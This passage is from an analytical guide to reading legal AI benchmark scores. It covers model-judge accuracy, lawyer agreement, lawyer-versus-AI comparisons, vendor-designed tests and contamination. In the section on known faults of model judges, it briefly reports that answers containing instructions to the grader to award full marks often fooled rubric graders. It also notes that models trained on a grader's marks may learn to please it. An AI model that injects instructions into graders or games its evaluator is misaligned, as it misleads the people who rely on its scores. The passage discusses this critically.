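| Drafting without any later check or revision | −1.2 |

A gain of 1.5 points is large in relative terms, because the five models named in the May results completed only about 4% of tasks on average. With so few completed tasks, though, the difference may come from a small number of runs.

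These correlations don't establish that checking caused the better results. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most tasks and revised its own work most visibly, so the pattern may partly reflect a better model that happens to check more. Easier tasks could also produce this pattern if they leave an agent more room to go back over its draft.

Geng and Liu come closer to testing the cause, because they kept the model the same and changed the procedure around it. Their system, Parthenon, gives the agent written work plans and tools that check dates, figures and citations, and it requires a final check. With it, GPT-5.5 completed 137 of 1,251 tasks instead of 47, and met 89.9% of the criteria instead of 79.8%. The test doesn't isolate the effect of checking, since Parthenon also supplies the work plans and a store of legal reference material. It has a work plan for every task in the benchmark. Geng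 and Liu took precautions to keep answers out of the plans, but the gain may be smaller on matters without a written plan.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same additions raised the share of criteria met from 82.8% to 90.2%, but the number of completed tasks rose only from 148 to 150. A firm that looked only at the all-pass rate would have seen almost no improvement, although the average memo had about four fewer failed criteria for a lawyer to fix.

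## Checking how the answers were graded

Geng and Liu report that a system met 90.2% of the criteria, as graded by a language model. Most tests of long legal tasks now use a language model as the grader because lawyers' time is expensive. The grader's mistakes affect the score. Lawyers also grade inconsistently, which limits how well we can check the model's grades against theirs.

### How far lawyers agree with one another

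In a 1968 study, 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, reports that the reliability was .58 for a single professor's marks and .96 for the average of all 17. A reliability of 1 would mean that marks differ only because the essays differ. At .58, a good part of the difference between two marks comes from who did the marking.

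Averaging helps because individual leanings partly cancel out. If one grader has reliability r, the standard formula for the average of k graders is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = .58 and k = 17, this gives 9.86/10.28, or .96, which matches the study. The result would be about .73 with two professors and .81 with three.

Graders' leanings can change marks considerably. In a German mock exam for beginners, 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts using the model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same script were on average 6.5 points apart on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. Nagl also cites studies in which essays got higher marks if they were longer, used more legal jargon or had neater handwriting, and in which graders gave marks closer to one they had already seen.

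A detailed point scheme reduces disagreement between markers but doesn't eliminate it. In another German mock exam, the spread between markers was 5.25 points in the group without a point scheme and 2.94 points in the group with one. So when a vendor reports that "lawyers rated" its product highly, it matters how many lawyers marked each answer, and whether they worked independently and used the same written criteria.

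### Five ways to grade a legal answer

| Method | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer gives an overall mark | A law school essay | Whether another lawyer would agree, and why the answer earned its mark |
| A lawyer grades against a rubric | The Japanese contract revisions | Merits and faults that nobody wrote into the rubric |
| A program or person matches the answer to an answer key | CUAD and the survey of state unemployment laws | Correct answers that the key omits or words differently |
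| A model judge applies a rubric | Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) | Whatever the rubric omits, and the judge's own errors |
| A lawyer or model picks the better of two answers | *JudgmentBench*, described below | Whether either answer is good enough to use |

An answer key works well for yes-or-no questions if the key is right, but even the US Department of Labor's survey of unemployment laws had gaps. Keys are weaker for open-ended work. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports that experienced attorneys preferred the answer from its CoCounsel Legal product to the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 complex tasks. The company is reporting on its own product, but if the result is roughly right, a grader who treated the reference as the only good answer would have marked down some better work. Programs that score an answer by counting the words it shares with a reference, such as the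 widely used ROUGE, do even worse. On legal summaries, ROUGE scores had a correlation of only .13 to .21 with experts' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of grading legal answers, rubrics and pairwise choices. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 30 tasks from Harvey's older BigLaw Bench at three levels of quality, which the researchers set by changing the instructions. Then 51 practising lawyers either scored the answers on Harvey's rubrics or chose the better of two. Lawyers who compared two answers picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put the higher-level answer ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The comparisons were also quicker, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

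The better answers also tended to be longer, which weakens this evidence against rubrics. Yang and colleagues therefore rewrote the weaker answers in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that share applied to all the comparisons, removing it would leave the lawyers at about 56% accuracy, close to the rubrics. Some of the extra length may have reflected real quality, since covering an exception takes space. Yang and colleagues add that the rubrics' weak result may be specific to these rubrics, or may come from a poor match between them and the qualities that the instructions varied. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

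A rubric probably works better for a due diligence memo, because the main danger is a missing issue and a rubric shows what the memo got wrong. Comparing drafts may suit a negotiating letter, since two lawyers could accept every fact and still prefer different drafts. Guha (2026) argues in *LegalBench2* that much legal work is like the letter. Its quality is a matter of degree and experts may reasonably disagree about it, so a rubric of right and wrong items doesn't capture it well.

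### How well model judges track experts

How accurately a model grades depends heavily on what the testers give it. When open models graded German criminal-law answers with neither a sample solution nor a rubric, their marks barely correlated with the human graders'. In another German study, GPT-5 graded student scripts with and without a sample solution and the examiner's grading scheme. Having both raised its agreement with the human graders from .31 to .60 in criminal law and from .58 to .91 in public law, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The grading scheme helped more than the sample solution did.

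A rubric written for the task probably helps because it specifies in advance which points of law matter. Without one, the judge has to solve the problem itself before grading an answer, and Nagl cites evidence that judges without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions they can answer themselves. However, the same materials lowered the agreement of GPT-5.1, a later model, and the public-law result comes from only 16 scripts.

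*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, makes one of the more careful comparisons between a model's marks and those of human reviewers. Three reviewers marked each of 45 solutions without knowing whether a person, a model or both together had written it. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, had a reference solution and ten general criteria. Its marks correlated at .76 with the reviewers' average and typically differed from it by about 11 points out of 100. Agreement on whether a solution passed was .60, on a scale where 0 is again chance level. These figures are middling, but the reviewers' own highest and lowest marks for a solution were 24 points apart on average.

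Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer. In one version of the test, they used the mark given by the person who had set the task as the standard, and checked whether the judge came about as close to it as each of the five reviewers did. The judge matched or beat three of the five reviewers on solutions written by people, but none on solutions written by models. The other five judges they tested also did worse on model-written solutions. Most legal benchmarks grade only model-written work, so the result for model-written solutions is the relevant one, but it comes from 15 solutions and five reviewers, which is too few to settle the question.

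Vals AI tested three candidate judges for its Legal Research Bench on the kind of answers they would grade. The judges and three attorneys decided whether 45 model-written answers met 341 criteria.

| Grader | Matched the attorneys' majority | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Criteria passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 5.6% | 7.0% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 61.0% |
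| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 60.7% |
| Attorneys' majority | | | | 67.7% |

The judges were probably about as good as an extra attorney, and perhaps a little worse. Their agreement rate was higher than the 83.4% between pairs of attorneys, but as Nagl points out, the judges were compared with a majority and the attorneys with one another. Three attorneys are either unanimous or split two to one, so 83.4% agreement between pairs implies that they were unanimous on about 75% of the criteria, and that the average attorney sided with the majority about 92% of the time. The 92% figure favours the attorneys, because each one's vote helps to make the majority.

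The three judges were almost equally accurate but not equally strict. Sonnet's pass rate was 5.6 percentage points lower than GPT-5.4's on the same answers, a larger gap than the one between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Vals AI chose GPT-5.4 because its pass rate was closest to the attorneys' and its errors were more evenly split between wrong passes and wrong fails.

In a study of questions about statutes, almost all the grading errors were correct answers marked wrong. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) used questions about fire-safety rules that the public had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. GPT-4o answered them and then graded its own answers by comparing them with the agency's official ones. Two of the researchers also graded the answers, and GPT-4o agreed with them 88.3% of the time. It wrongly failed 10.8% of the answers and wrongly passed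 0.9%, so it reported 62.1% correct when the researchers counted 72.0%.

Most of the wrongly failed answers were to questions with a short official answer, where GPT-4o had given more detail than the agency. This kind of strictness penalizes systems that explain more, so it could lead to the wrong system being ranked first, as well as to scores that are too low. The researchers were not specialists in fire-safety law, though they could consult the official answer and the relevant rules.

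### Known faults of model judges

Language models used as graders tend to favour long answers, as people do, and some also favour whichever answer they see first. Good grading criteria can limit the preference for length. In *BenGER*, some of the strongest models wrote solutions of more than 2,000 words that still earned half marks or less for applying the law to the facts.

The same judge model may also grade the same answer differently on another run, and a new version can be stricter or more lenient than the old one. Nagl cites a case in which model updates shifted a judge's severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A vendor that shows its score rising over a year should therefore have regraded the old answers with the current judge.

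Marking down defensible alternatives is harder to fix. In a Thai bar exam study, three examiners disagreed about how to read an unclear grading rule. Of 26 judges, 22 gave marks in or near the range of the examiners' majority, and none followed the minority reading, which was also defensible. *BenGER*'s judge disagreed with the reviewers most over presentation and over results reached by a different route from the reference solution. An unexpected but sound argument may be the most valuable part of a lawyer's work on a case. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested with defensible alternative solutions.

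Some model graders miss errors that a lawyer would treat as fatal. In a Polish study, a model grader that had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points. A grader that adds up points can give a high score despite such an error, because the rest of the answer still earns points. Narayanan and Singh tried to avoid this problem by scoring a clause on its worst defect.

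An answer can also contain text addressed to the grader, such as an instruction to award full marks. Such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average across several rubric-based graders. Even if the vendor isn't cheating, a model trained on a grader's marks may learn to produce whatever that grader happens to like, and good marks from the same grader would then be weak evidence of good legal work.

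### Small errors and long rubrics

All-pass scoring makes a judge's mistakes much more expensive, because one wrong "fail" sinks the whole task. Suppose a deliverable meets all 60 of its criteria, and the judge wrongly fails 1% of criteria that an answer has met. If those mistakes are independent, the calculation is the same as for an agent's own failures, and the chance that the deliverable passes is

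0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

So a judge that is right 99% of the time would reject nearly half of all perfect work.

| Met criteria that the judge wrongly fails | Perfect answers passed, 10 criteria | Perfect answers passed, 60 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 74% |
| 1% | 90% | 55% |
| 2% | 82% | 30% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% |

Wrong passes raise the published pass rate, but not by enough to offset the wrong fails. Suppose that 40 of 100 deliverables are perfect and the other 60 miss one criterion each. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria met and wrongly passes 10% of those missed, about 22 of the perfect deliverables pass, along with 3 of the others. The published rate would be 25%, while the true rate is 40%.

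A judge's real mistakes are not independent, which reduces the effect. In Vals AI's study, GPT-5.4 wrongly failed far more than 1% of the criteria, yet its verdict on whether the whole answer passed matched the attorneys' majority for 39 of 45 answers (86.7%). Many of its mistakes must have been on answers that failed anyway. Those rubrics averaged only about nine criteria, however, so the same judge may not do as well with 60.

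The problem grows as models improve. The judges marked Gemini 4 Argon as meeting 96.3% of LAB's criteria. If they wrongly failed 1% of the criteria it actually met, about a quarter of its recorded failures were the judges' errors, and its true completion rate could have been well above the published 27%.

### Corrections to the Legal Agent Benchmark

LAB shows that grading a finished document can go wrong in many ways, even when the testers are careful. Grupen and colleagues graded each run several times, with judges from different model families, and averaged the results to limit bias. Vals AI uses two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, calculates a completion rate from each judge's grades, and publishes the average.

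Averaging keeps one judge's quirks from deciding the ranking, but it doesn't remove errors that both judges make at the same rate. If each wrongly fails 1% of the criteria met, each passes about 55% of perfect deliverables, so their average is also about 55%. A majority vote of three judges on every criterion would work much better. Two of the three would have to make the same mistake, which independent judges would do on only 0.03% of criteria, so about 98% of perfect deliverables would pass. Real judges are more likely than independent ones to make the same mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

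Three corrections changed the scores themselves:

- Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks that no answer could meet, and replaced a source document that didn't match its task. If the 17 criteria belonged to 17 different tasks, then 14% of the 120 tasks were impossible to complete, and a model that deserved 27% would have scored about 23%. The share of criteria met would have fallen by only about 0.2 points, so nobody would have noticed the fault from that number.
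- The judges at first couldn't see tracked changes in Word files. Vals AI noticed this while running the benchmark, and corrected the software so that judges see inserted and deleted text. Until then, a judge grading a redline was missing the part that makes it a redline. A later update also made Word comments visible.
- Vals AI changed how it calculates the share of criteria met. It used to count a criterion only if both judges passed it, and now it averages the two judges' pass rates, as Harvey does. If each judge passed 96% of the criteria and they failed entirely different ones, the old method would give 92% and the new one 96%.

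The testers deserve credit for these corrections, and outsiders found the problem with tracked changes because Harvey had published its software. A vendor's private test may have similar faults that nobody outside the company can find.

Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of LAB, has also changed its grading. In July it used a single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, after checking it against a panel of leading models. It now averages three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. All three companies have models in the ranking, but Artificial Analysis found that the judges favoured their own companies' models very little. Agreement among models can't show that a lawyer would agree with them, though. In a Brazilian benchmark based on exams for magistrates, the model judges' rankings matched one another almost perfectly, but they were not compared with any human grader's.

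### What to ask about a published grade

A buyer can ask a vendor these questions or look for the answers in the documents that come with a score. A missing answer is a reason to give the score less weight, though it doesn't make the score wrong.

- Who graded the answers? If lawyers did, how many marked each answer, and did they see one another's marks?
- What did the grader have in front of it? A judge needs criteria written for the task, and for a redline it needs the tracked changes. To catch invented terms, it also needs the source documents.
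- Who wrote the rubric or answer key, and has anyone checked that a good lawyer's answer would pass?
- How often did the judge agree with lawyers on answers written by models? A comparison with other judges, or on answers written by students, is weaker evidence.
- How many criteria did the judge wrongly pass, and how many did it wrongly fail? A single agreement rate hides the difference, and wrong passes are the more dangerous for someone who plans to rely on the work.
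- How often did the lawyers agree with one another, measured in the same way as the judge?
- What happens to a sound answer that departs from the reference?
- Did the same version of the judge grade every system in the comparison, and does the judge come from a company whose model is in it?
- For an all-pass rate, how long are the rubrics, and how do the testers combine the verdicts of several judges?
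- Can the buyer see some graded answers, including a few that failed? A lawyer who regrades ten of them against the same rubric will not get a precise error rate, but will soon see whether the failures are ones that would matter to a client.

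## Reading comparisons with human lawyers

A score of 80% on a legal test means more to a buyer who knows how lawyers score on the same test. Testers call the lawyers' score the lawyer baseline, and vendors like to quote it when their product scores higher. In 2025 Alexi, which sells legal research software, advertised that its product had scored 80% for accuracy against 71% for lawyers. The 80% is easy to misread as the share of questions the product answers correctly, which the test didn't measure.

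### What makes a comparison fair

The results depend on which lawyers took the test, because a finance lawyer will usually do better on credit agreements than a generalist. They also depend on time and tools, since answering from memory in three minutes is a different job from answering with a legal database and a whole afternoon. Giving lawyers and models identical instructions removes something lawyers rely on in practice, the chance to ask who will read the answer and how much detail that reader wants.

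The graders shouldn't know who wrote each answer. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students consistently gave documents labelled as human work higher marks for correctness than those labelled as AI work. A comparison without blinding would therefore probably favour the lawyers. Blinding doesn't remove every bias, though, because model answers tend to be longer and graders tend to prefer longer answers.

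Three published comparisons show how much these conditions vary. In February 2025, Vals AI compared AI products with lawyers on seven kinds of task. Its *VLAIR* (2025), published that October, did the same for legal research. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, May 2026) compared models with people who teach contract law.

| | Seven legal tasks (February 2025) | Legal research (October 2025) | Contracts teaching (May 2026) |
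|---|---|---|---|
| Who the humans were | Independent lawyers hired through a legal services company, who didn't know it was a test | Lawyers from a US firm with research experience | 16 law professors |
| Time | Two weeks | Two weeks | About three minutes per answer |
| Tools | Ordinary tools, no generative AI | Anything except generative AI | Mostly memory |
| Graders | A model judge | At least two lawyers or law librarians per answer | The same professors, but never on their own answers |
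| Blind grading | Yes, according to Vals AI | Yes | Yes |

### Reading and marking up documents

Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers for the February 2025 test. The four products tested were CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters, Vincent AI from vLex, Harvey Assistant, and Oliver from the start-up Vecflow. Each vendor chose which tasks to enter.

| Task | Questions | Lawyers | Products |
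|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 30 | 70.1% | 72.7–94.8% |
| Summarising a document | 20 | 50.3% | 58.9–77.2% |
| Analysing court transcripts | 30 | 53.7% | 64.8–77.8% |
| Extracting information | 30 | 71.1% | 64.0–75.1% |
| Building a chronology | 10 | 80.2% | 66.9–80.2% |
| Redlining | 20 | 79.7% | 53.6–65.0% |
| Research on company filings | 100 | 70.1% | 55.2% (one product) |

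The lawyers' 50.3% for summaries is the share of expected points that the model judge found in their answers, not the share of summaries that were correct. The lawyers wrote much shorter answers than the products and lost points for it. Asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach, they correctly answered yes, but didn't mention that in some circumstances the other side first had time to fix the problem. All the products mentioned this. It was a real omission, because a client would want to know, but a partner could have got the detail by asking one more question.

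Scoring answers by counting expected points also does little to penalise wrong ones. One question asked what had changed in a marked-up licence agreement, where the only change was a new indemnity. The lawyers found it, as did Harvey, but Harvey's long answer also listed many changes that nobody had made. Vals AI gave a second review only to failing scores, which catches points the judge wrongly refused but not points it wrongly awarded.

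Chance could explain some of the gaps. Vals AI prints "± 4.8" beside the lawyers' redlining score, which matches the standard error for the 69 points in that task. The 95% interval is about twice as wide, from roughly 70% to 89%. In the extraction task, Harvey's lead of four percentage points over the lawyers is smaller than the standard error of the difference. That task is better read as a tie, although Vals AI counts it among the four tasks in which the products came out ahead.

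The lawyers' lead in redlining is larger. Harvey's score appears as 65.0% in the table of results and 59.4% in the text. The 59.4% is probably right, because it corresponds to 41 of the 69 points, while no whole number of points gives 65.0%. The questions were too open-ended for the dedicated redlining features in Harvey and Vincent AI, so the testers used the products' general assistants. The result is therefore good evidence that general assistants in early 2025 couldn't be trusted to redline a contract on their own, but weak evidence about redlining products, then or now.

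The comparison on company filings research was uneven because the lawyers could use Google and the SEC's own search page, while the products may not have had access to every type of filing. The 15-point gap is between the lawyers and one start-up's product, Oliver, because Harvey withdrew from the task and the other two vendors never entered it.

Vendors could withdraw from any task before publication. According to LawSites, a legal technology blog, LexisNexis withdrew from everything except legal research after Vals AI had written the report. LexisNexis said in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) that the timing didn't work. Whatever the reason, a test that lets vendors withdraw late will tend to publish the scores they are happy with. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

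For corporate work, two individual questions are more useful than the averages. One was to find any most-favoured-nation clause, which promises a customer terms as good as anyone else's. The contract contained such a promise but never used the name, and only the lawyers and CoCounsel found it. The other was to extract 40 details from three credit agreements. CoCounsel got 61.7% of them right, Vincent AI 40%, the lawyers 39.2%, Harvey 36.7% and Oliver 11.7%. CoCounsel did much better than the lawyers, but someone would still have had to check every entry in its table before using it in a deal.

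### Legal research

The October 2025 comparison was better designed. At least two human graders marked each anonymised answer, and a third checked every score of zero. The roughly 200 questions came from law firms including Paul Weiss and Paul Hastings. Three products built for lawyers (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, which made up half the overall score, the products scored 78% to 81% and the lawyers 71%.

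Each answer could earn up to three points for accuracy. An answer got three points if it was correct with at most minor omissions, two if its conclusion was correct but it had small errors or gaps, and one if its substance was correct but its errors were serious enough to call its reliability into question. A score of 80% is therefore an average of 2.4 points. A product would reach that average if 80% of its answers were fully correct and the rest earned nothing, or if 40% were fully correct and the other 60% had small errors. Alexi's "80% accuracy" could describe either product, and a lawyer checking the answers would find the two very different to work with.

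The lawyers received fewer zeros and more partial marks than the products. Vals AI attributes this to short answers that left out part of the expected content. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over non-profit organisations, the lawyers cited the statutory definition and one case without explaining the exceptions, and scored 18%. All the products explained the exceptions and scored 80% or more. Some of the products' zeros came from technical failures rather than legal errors, so the number of zeros doesn't show whether the lawyers or the products were badly wrong more often.

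The lawyers did better than the products on a securities law question about what California law allows when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. They understood that "sponsor" meant a financial sponsor and that the sale was of securities, and they scored 100%. The products scored between 3% and 80%, because some answered as if the question were about real estate and some missed the right provisions. Corporate lawyers use many words in specialized senses like this, usually without defining them.

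Vals AI also reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by 31 points on average, and that the lawyers' margin where they won was 9 points. These figures can't describe a typical product, because they would put AI about 21 points ahead overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), and the actual lead was 5 to 9 points. One possible explanation is that Vals AI compared the lawyers with the best of the four answers to each question. A user can't count on getting that answer, because nobody knows in advance which product will give it.

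The study supports the modest claim that, in mid-2025, these four products answered single research questions somewhat more completely than lawyers working alone without generative AI. Their lead of about seven points on 200 questions is probably not due to chance, but the differences among the products are too small to rank them. The lawyers had two weeks, but LawSites reports that they averaged about 23 minutes per question. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that they apparently had no strong incentive to research further and no supervising partner to send the work back.

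The study omits Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and vLex, whose research tools most lawyers use. A vLex spokesperson told LawSites that the test wasn't designed for enterprise AI tools. Artificial Lawyer suggests a simpler reason for their absence, that a big brand has more to lose than a start-up from finishing even one point behind. ChatGPT matched the specialised products on accuracy but was weaker on citing authority, at 70% against an average of 76%.

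### Short answers from law professors

Salinas and colleagues asked which of two answers an expert would rather give to a student, which a marking scheme can't settle. They invited the 60 professors who had recently taught from one contracts casebook, and 16 agreed. The professors supplied questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. One was whether the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz can still claim a promised $10,000 if the person who offered it revokes the offer through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there.

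Each professor answered ten questions written by colleagues, spending about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions at similar length, and NotebookLM drew on the casebook. The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers. They had to choose one answer from each pair and could flag either as harmful to learning.

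The 16 graders preferred the model's answer to the professor's about 75% of the time, and the lowest rate for any grader was 56%. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12% of the professors'. Results varied widely among the professors. The best professor's answers were preferred to the models' about half the time and the worst professor's 3% of the time, while the share of a professor's answers flagged as harmful ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

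This is strong evidence that the models of 2025 could write short explanations of basic contract law that experts find as good as those of the best professors in the group. Longer answers tended to win, but the models won more often than the length and style of their answers would predict. The 2,918 judgements are weaker evidence than they seem because they cover only 40 questions and 153 answers by professors, which the judges saw repeatedly.

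A 75% win rate shows how often judges preferred the model's answer, not how often that answer was right. A model that was slightly clearer every time would win every contest. The 3.5% flag rate isn't an error rate for legal advice either, because judges took about 45 seconds per pair and could miss a confident mistake or flag an accurate but confusing answer. Client advice also depends on the client's documents and on the current law of a particular state, and the test included neither. A lawyer advising on a $50 million contract would do research first, but the researchers asked the professors not to.

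The ABA Journal ran the headline "Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds", but the study didn't measure what students learned. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, told Stanford Law School that the team was "not advocating for wholesale adoption of AI tutors", but that blanket scepticism might be equally unwarranted.

### Errors in contracts that lawyers have signed off

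Lawyers also make mistakes in their everyday work. Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* reports drafting issues in 60% of 3,019 signed agreements that more than 500 public companies filed between 2005 and 2026. Spellbook sells contract review software and used its own product for the review.

Most of the errors were minor, but some were not. A mining company's loan agreement set the borrowing limit at $1,560,000 in words and $1,750,000 in figures. A technology company's notes said that interest on the bonds starts to accrue on their maturity date, so read literally, the bonds would never pay interest. A purchase agreement required all disputes to be resolved in the Texas courts and also required all of them to be resolved by arbitration.

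Spellbook classes 94 of the 3,661 issues, or about one in 40, as "high-risk", meaning that the mistake changes the agreement in a substantially negative way for at least one party. That is about three high-risk issues per 100 contracts. The rate was much higher in deal documents, at 12 per 100 for stock and asset purchase agreements and 15 per 100 for note purchase agreements.

The examples are convincing, but the 60% figure is harder to trust. Spellbook calls its figures a floor because it ran its tool in a conservative mode, but it doesn't report how many of the tool's flags lawyers confirmed. If the tool found every real problem but also flagged one sound contract in five, the true share of contracts with issues would be 50%. If it flagged two sound contracts in five, the share would be 33%. Models often make such mistakes when reviewing contracts, as the tests on CUAD showed. Spellbook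 also defines an issue broadly, including ambiguities and clauses that "may not work as written".

The review also has no comparable results for AI, because Spellbook didn't count a model's mistakes in drafting the same agreements or plant errors to see how many its tool would miss. It shows that lawyers let drafting errors through in large, heavily negotiated deals and that software can find some of them, but not that software working alone would let fewer through.

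### Whether matching the average lawyer is enough

Spellbook compares AI errors in law to crashes by self-driving cars, which make the news while far more numerous human crashes don't. The argument is strong because clients already accept that lawyers make mistakes, and a standard of perfection would rule out every lawyer as well as every system. If a system makes no more mistakes than the lawyer who would otherwise do the work, refusing to use it costs the client money without improving accuracy, since the February 2025 products were six to 80 times faster than the lawyers. Systems can also do work that would otherwise not get done, since few companies pay a lawyer to reread 5,000 old supply contracts.

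This argument relies on an average, but the professors' harmful-answer rates ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so a system could beat the average and still be much worse than the person a client had in mind. Lawyer baselines also usually measure one person working alone. In a transaction, an associate's work goes to a partner and then to the other side's lawyers, who have good reason to look for mistakes, so a system that matches the associate has matched only the first stage. For most firms, the more useful comparison is between a lawyer with the system and a lawyer without it, which researchers have tested in separate experiments.

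A second objection is that one system's errors repeat. Suppose the buyer of a company is reviewing 200 leases that share the same assignment clause, and any reader, human or machine, has a 5% chance of misunderstanding it. If a different lawyer reads each lease, about ten readings will be wrong, almost certainly between 3 and 17. If one system reads them all and always reads the clause the same way, there is a 95% chance that all 200 readings are right and a 5% chance that all 200 are wrong. Both cases average ten wrong readings. A buyer can tolerate ten misread leases, but 200 might change the price of the company.

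Real errors fall between these extremes. Lawyers repeat errors too, because they copy from the same precedents and one lawyer may read fifty of the leases. Systems don't always give the same answer twice, as the test of Lexis's fifty-state tool showed. Still, the evidence suggests models' errors cluster more than people's would. In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment with hidden contract terms, models did better than lawyers on average, but a few contracts accounted for most of the models' mistakes.

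However, a repeated error is easy to find if someone looks. If ten errors are scattered across 200 leases, one per lease, a careful lawyer who rereads 10 leases has only about a 40% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the system has misread the same clause in every lease, the lawyer will find the error in the first lease checked, and one correction will fix the other 199. A firm can also test a system before using it, which is hard to do with each new associate.

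The objection is much weaker where a lawyer reads even a small sample of the system's work than where nobody checks it. Matching the average lawyer seems a good enough reason to let a system do the first pass through a set of contracts, but a poor reason to drop the review that would follow an associate's first pass. That review also needs to be partly independent of the system. If the buyer's and seller's lawyers both rely on the same model, it may misread the same clause for both of them, and each side would then catch fewer of the other's mistakes than usual.

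## Judging whether a published score applies to the work in hand

A score can be a poor guide to a particular job even if the grading was careful and the comparison with lawyers was fair. The testers may have chosen unusual questions, the model may have seen the answers in training, the law may have changed since the test, or the product on sale may differ from the one tested. Before running any tests, a buyer can find many of these problems by reading the documents that come with the score.

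### Who chose the questions

In June 2026 LegalOn, which sells contract review software, published a benchmark that ranked its own product first. *2026 Contract Review Benchmark* (Melli, 2026) describes 3,282 comparisons of LegalOn's reviews with those of 11 general models. The reviews covered 21 requirements that LegalOn considers "precision-critical", such as that a confidentiality agreement must define the purpose for which the parties share information. A model judge picked the better review in each pair without knowing which system had written it. It judged each pair once in each order, and a win counted only if it made the same choice both times.

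LegalOn finished 87 points ahead of its closest rival on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. Under the usual Elo formula, that lead means winning about 62% of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−87/400)) ≈ 0.62

The choice of requirements probably helped LegalOn. Its software runs about 25 separate checks on each contract, each limited to one requirement and one article, while the rival models received the whole contract and all the requirements at once. Separate checks are better suited to requirements that depend on exact wording or a number. LegalOn replies that most in-house teams give general models everything at once, which may be true. But the test can't separate the benefit of LegalOn's legal expertise from that of asking one question at a time, which a firm could do with a general model.

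As in the test with law professors, the figures measure preference, not accuracy. On a requirement that a tenant must be able to assign or sublet without anyone's consent, the judge preferred LegalOn's review to the best rival's in 79% of comparisons. LegalOn then warns that an error here could let a tenant transfer the lease without consent, but the requirement is that the tenant can do so. The mistake may be only in the marketing text, but it is a good reason to ask for some of the graded reviews.

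Lewis, LegalOn's chief executive, defends the benchmark in a sponsored article, *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don't*. He points out that the requirements are ordinary and that models often found the right topic but missed the legal standard. He also concedes that no benchmark can replace a buyer's test on its own contracts. Choosing difficult provisions is reasonable, because much of a test that covered every clause equally would be about party names and governing law, which models already find easily. A buyer can use LegalOn's list as a guide to weak points without relying on its ranking.

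Some testers go further and keep only the questions that models get wrong, as Harvey did for its research benchmark. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly and the testers keep the 50 it missed. It will score about zero on the new test, although its error rate on ordinary questions is 5%. Another model with the same error rate but different mistakes would score much higher, because the testers didn't use its mistakes to select the questions.

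Hard tests leave room to measure progress and show developers which errors remain, unlike a test on which every model scores 98%. But hard questions don't guarantee a useful ranking. When Chen and colleagues ran seven large models on the 250 hardest legal tasks in PRBench, a test of professional reasoning from the data company Scale AI, all seven scored between 28.6% and 31.6%.

Test authors also decide whether every question has an answer. In CaseHOLD, a well-known test from 2021, a model reads a passage in which a court cites a case, and must pick from five candidates the holding the court gave. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, replaced the right holding with a wrong one in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions and added the option "none of these". Six general models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. Most were small, cheap models, and Demir ran them with little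 reasoning effort, so stronger models or more reasoning effort may give better results. The original test could not have revealed this error because it always included the right holding, whereas in real research the right case is often missing from the search results.

### Whether the model has seen the answers

Once someone publishes a test, its questions and answers can end up in the text used to train later models, a problem researchers call contamination. LegalBench, a public collection of 162 mostly short legal tasks from 2023, is one of the tests exposed to it. According to Chen and colleagues, 38 of those tasks come from CUAD and another 34 from a public set of merger agreements. A vendor that quotes good scores on both CUAD and LegalBench is therefore partly counting results on the same contracts twice.

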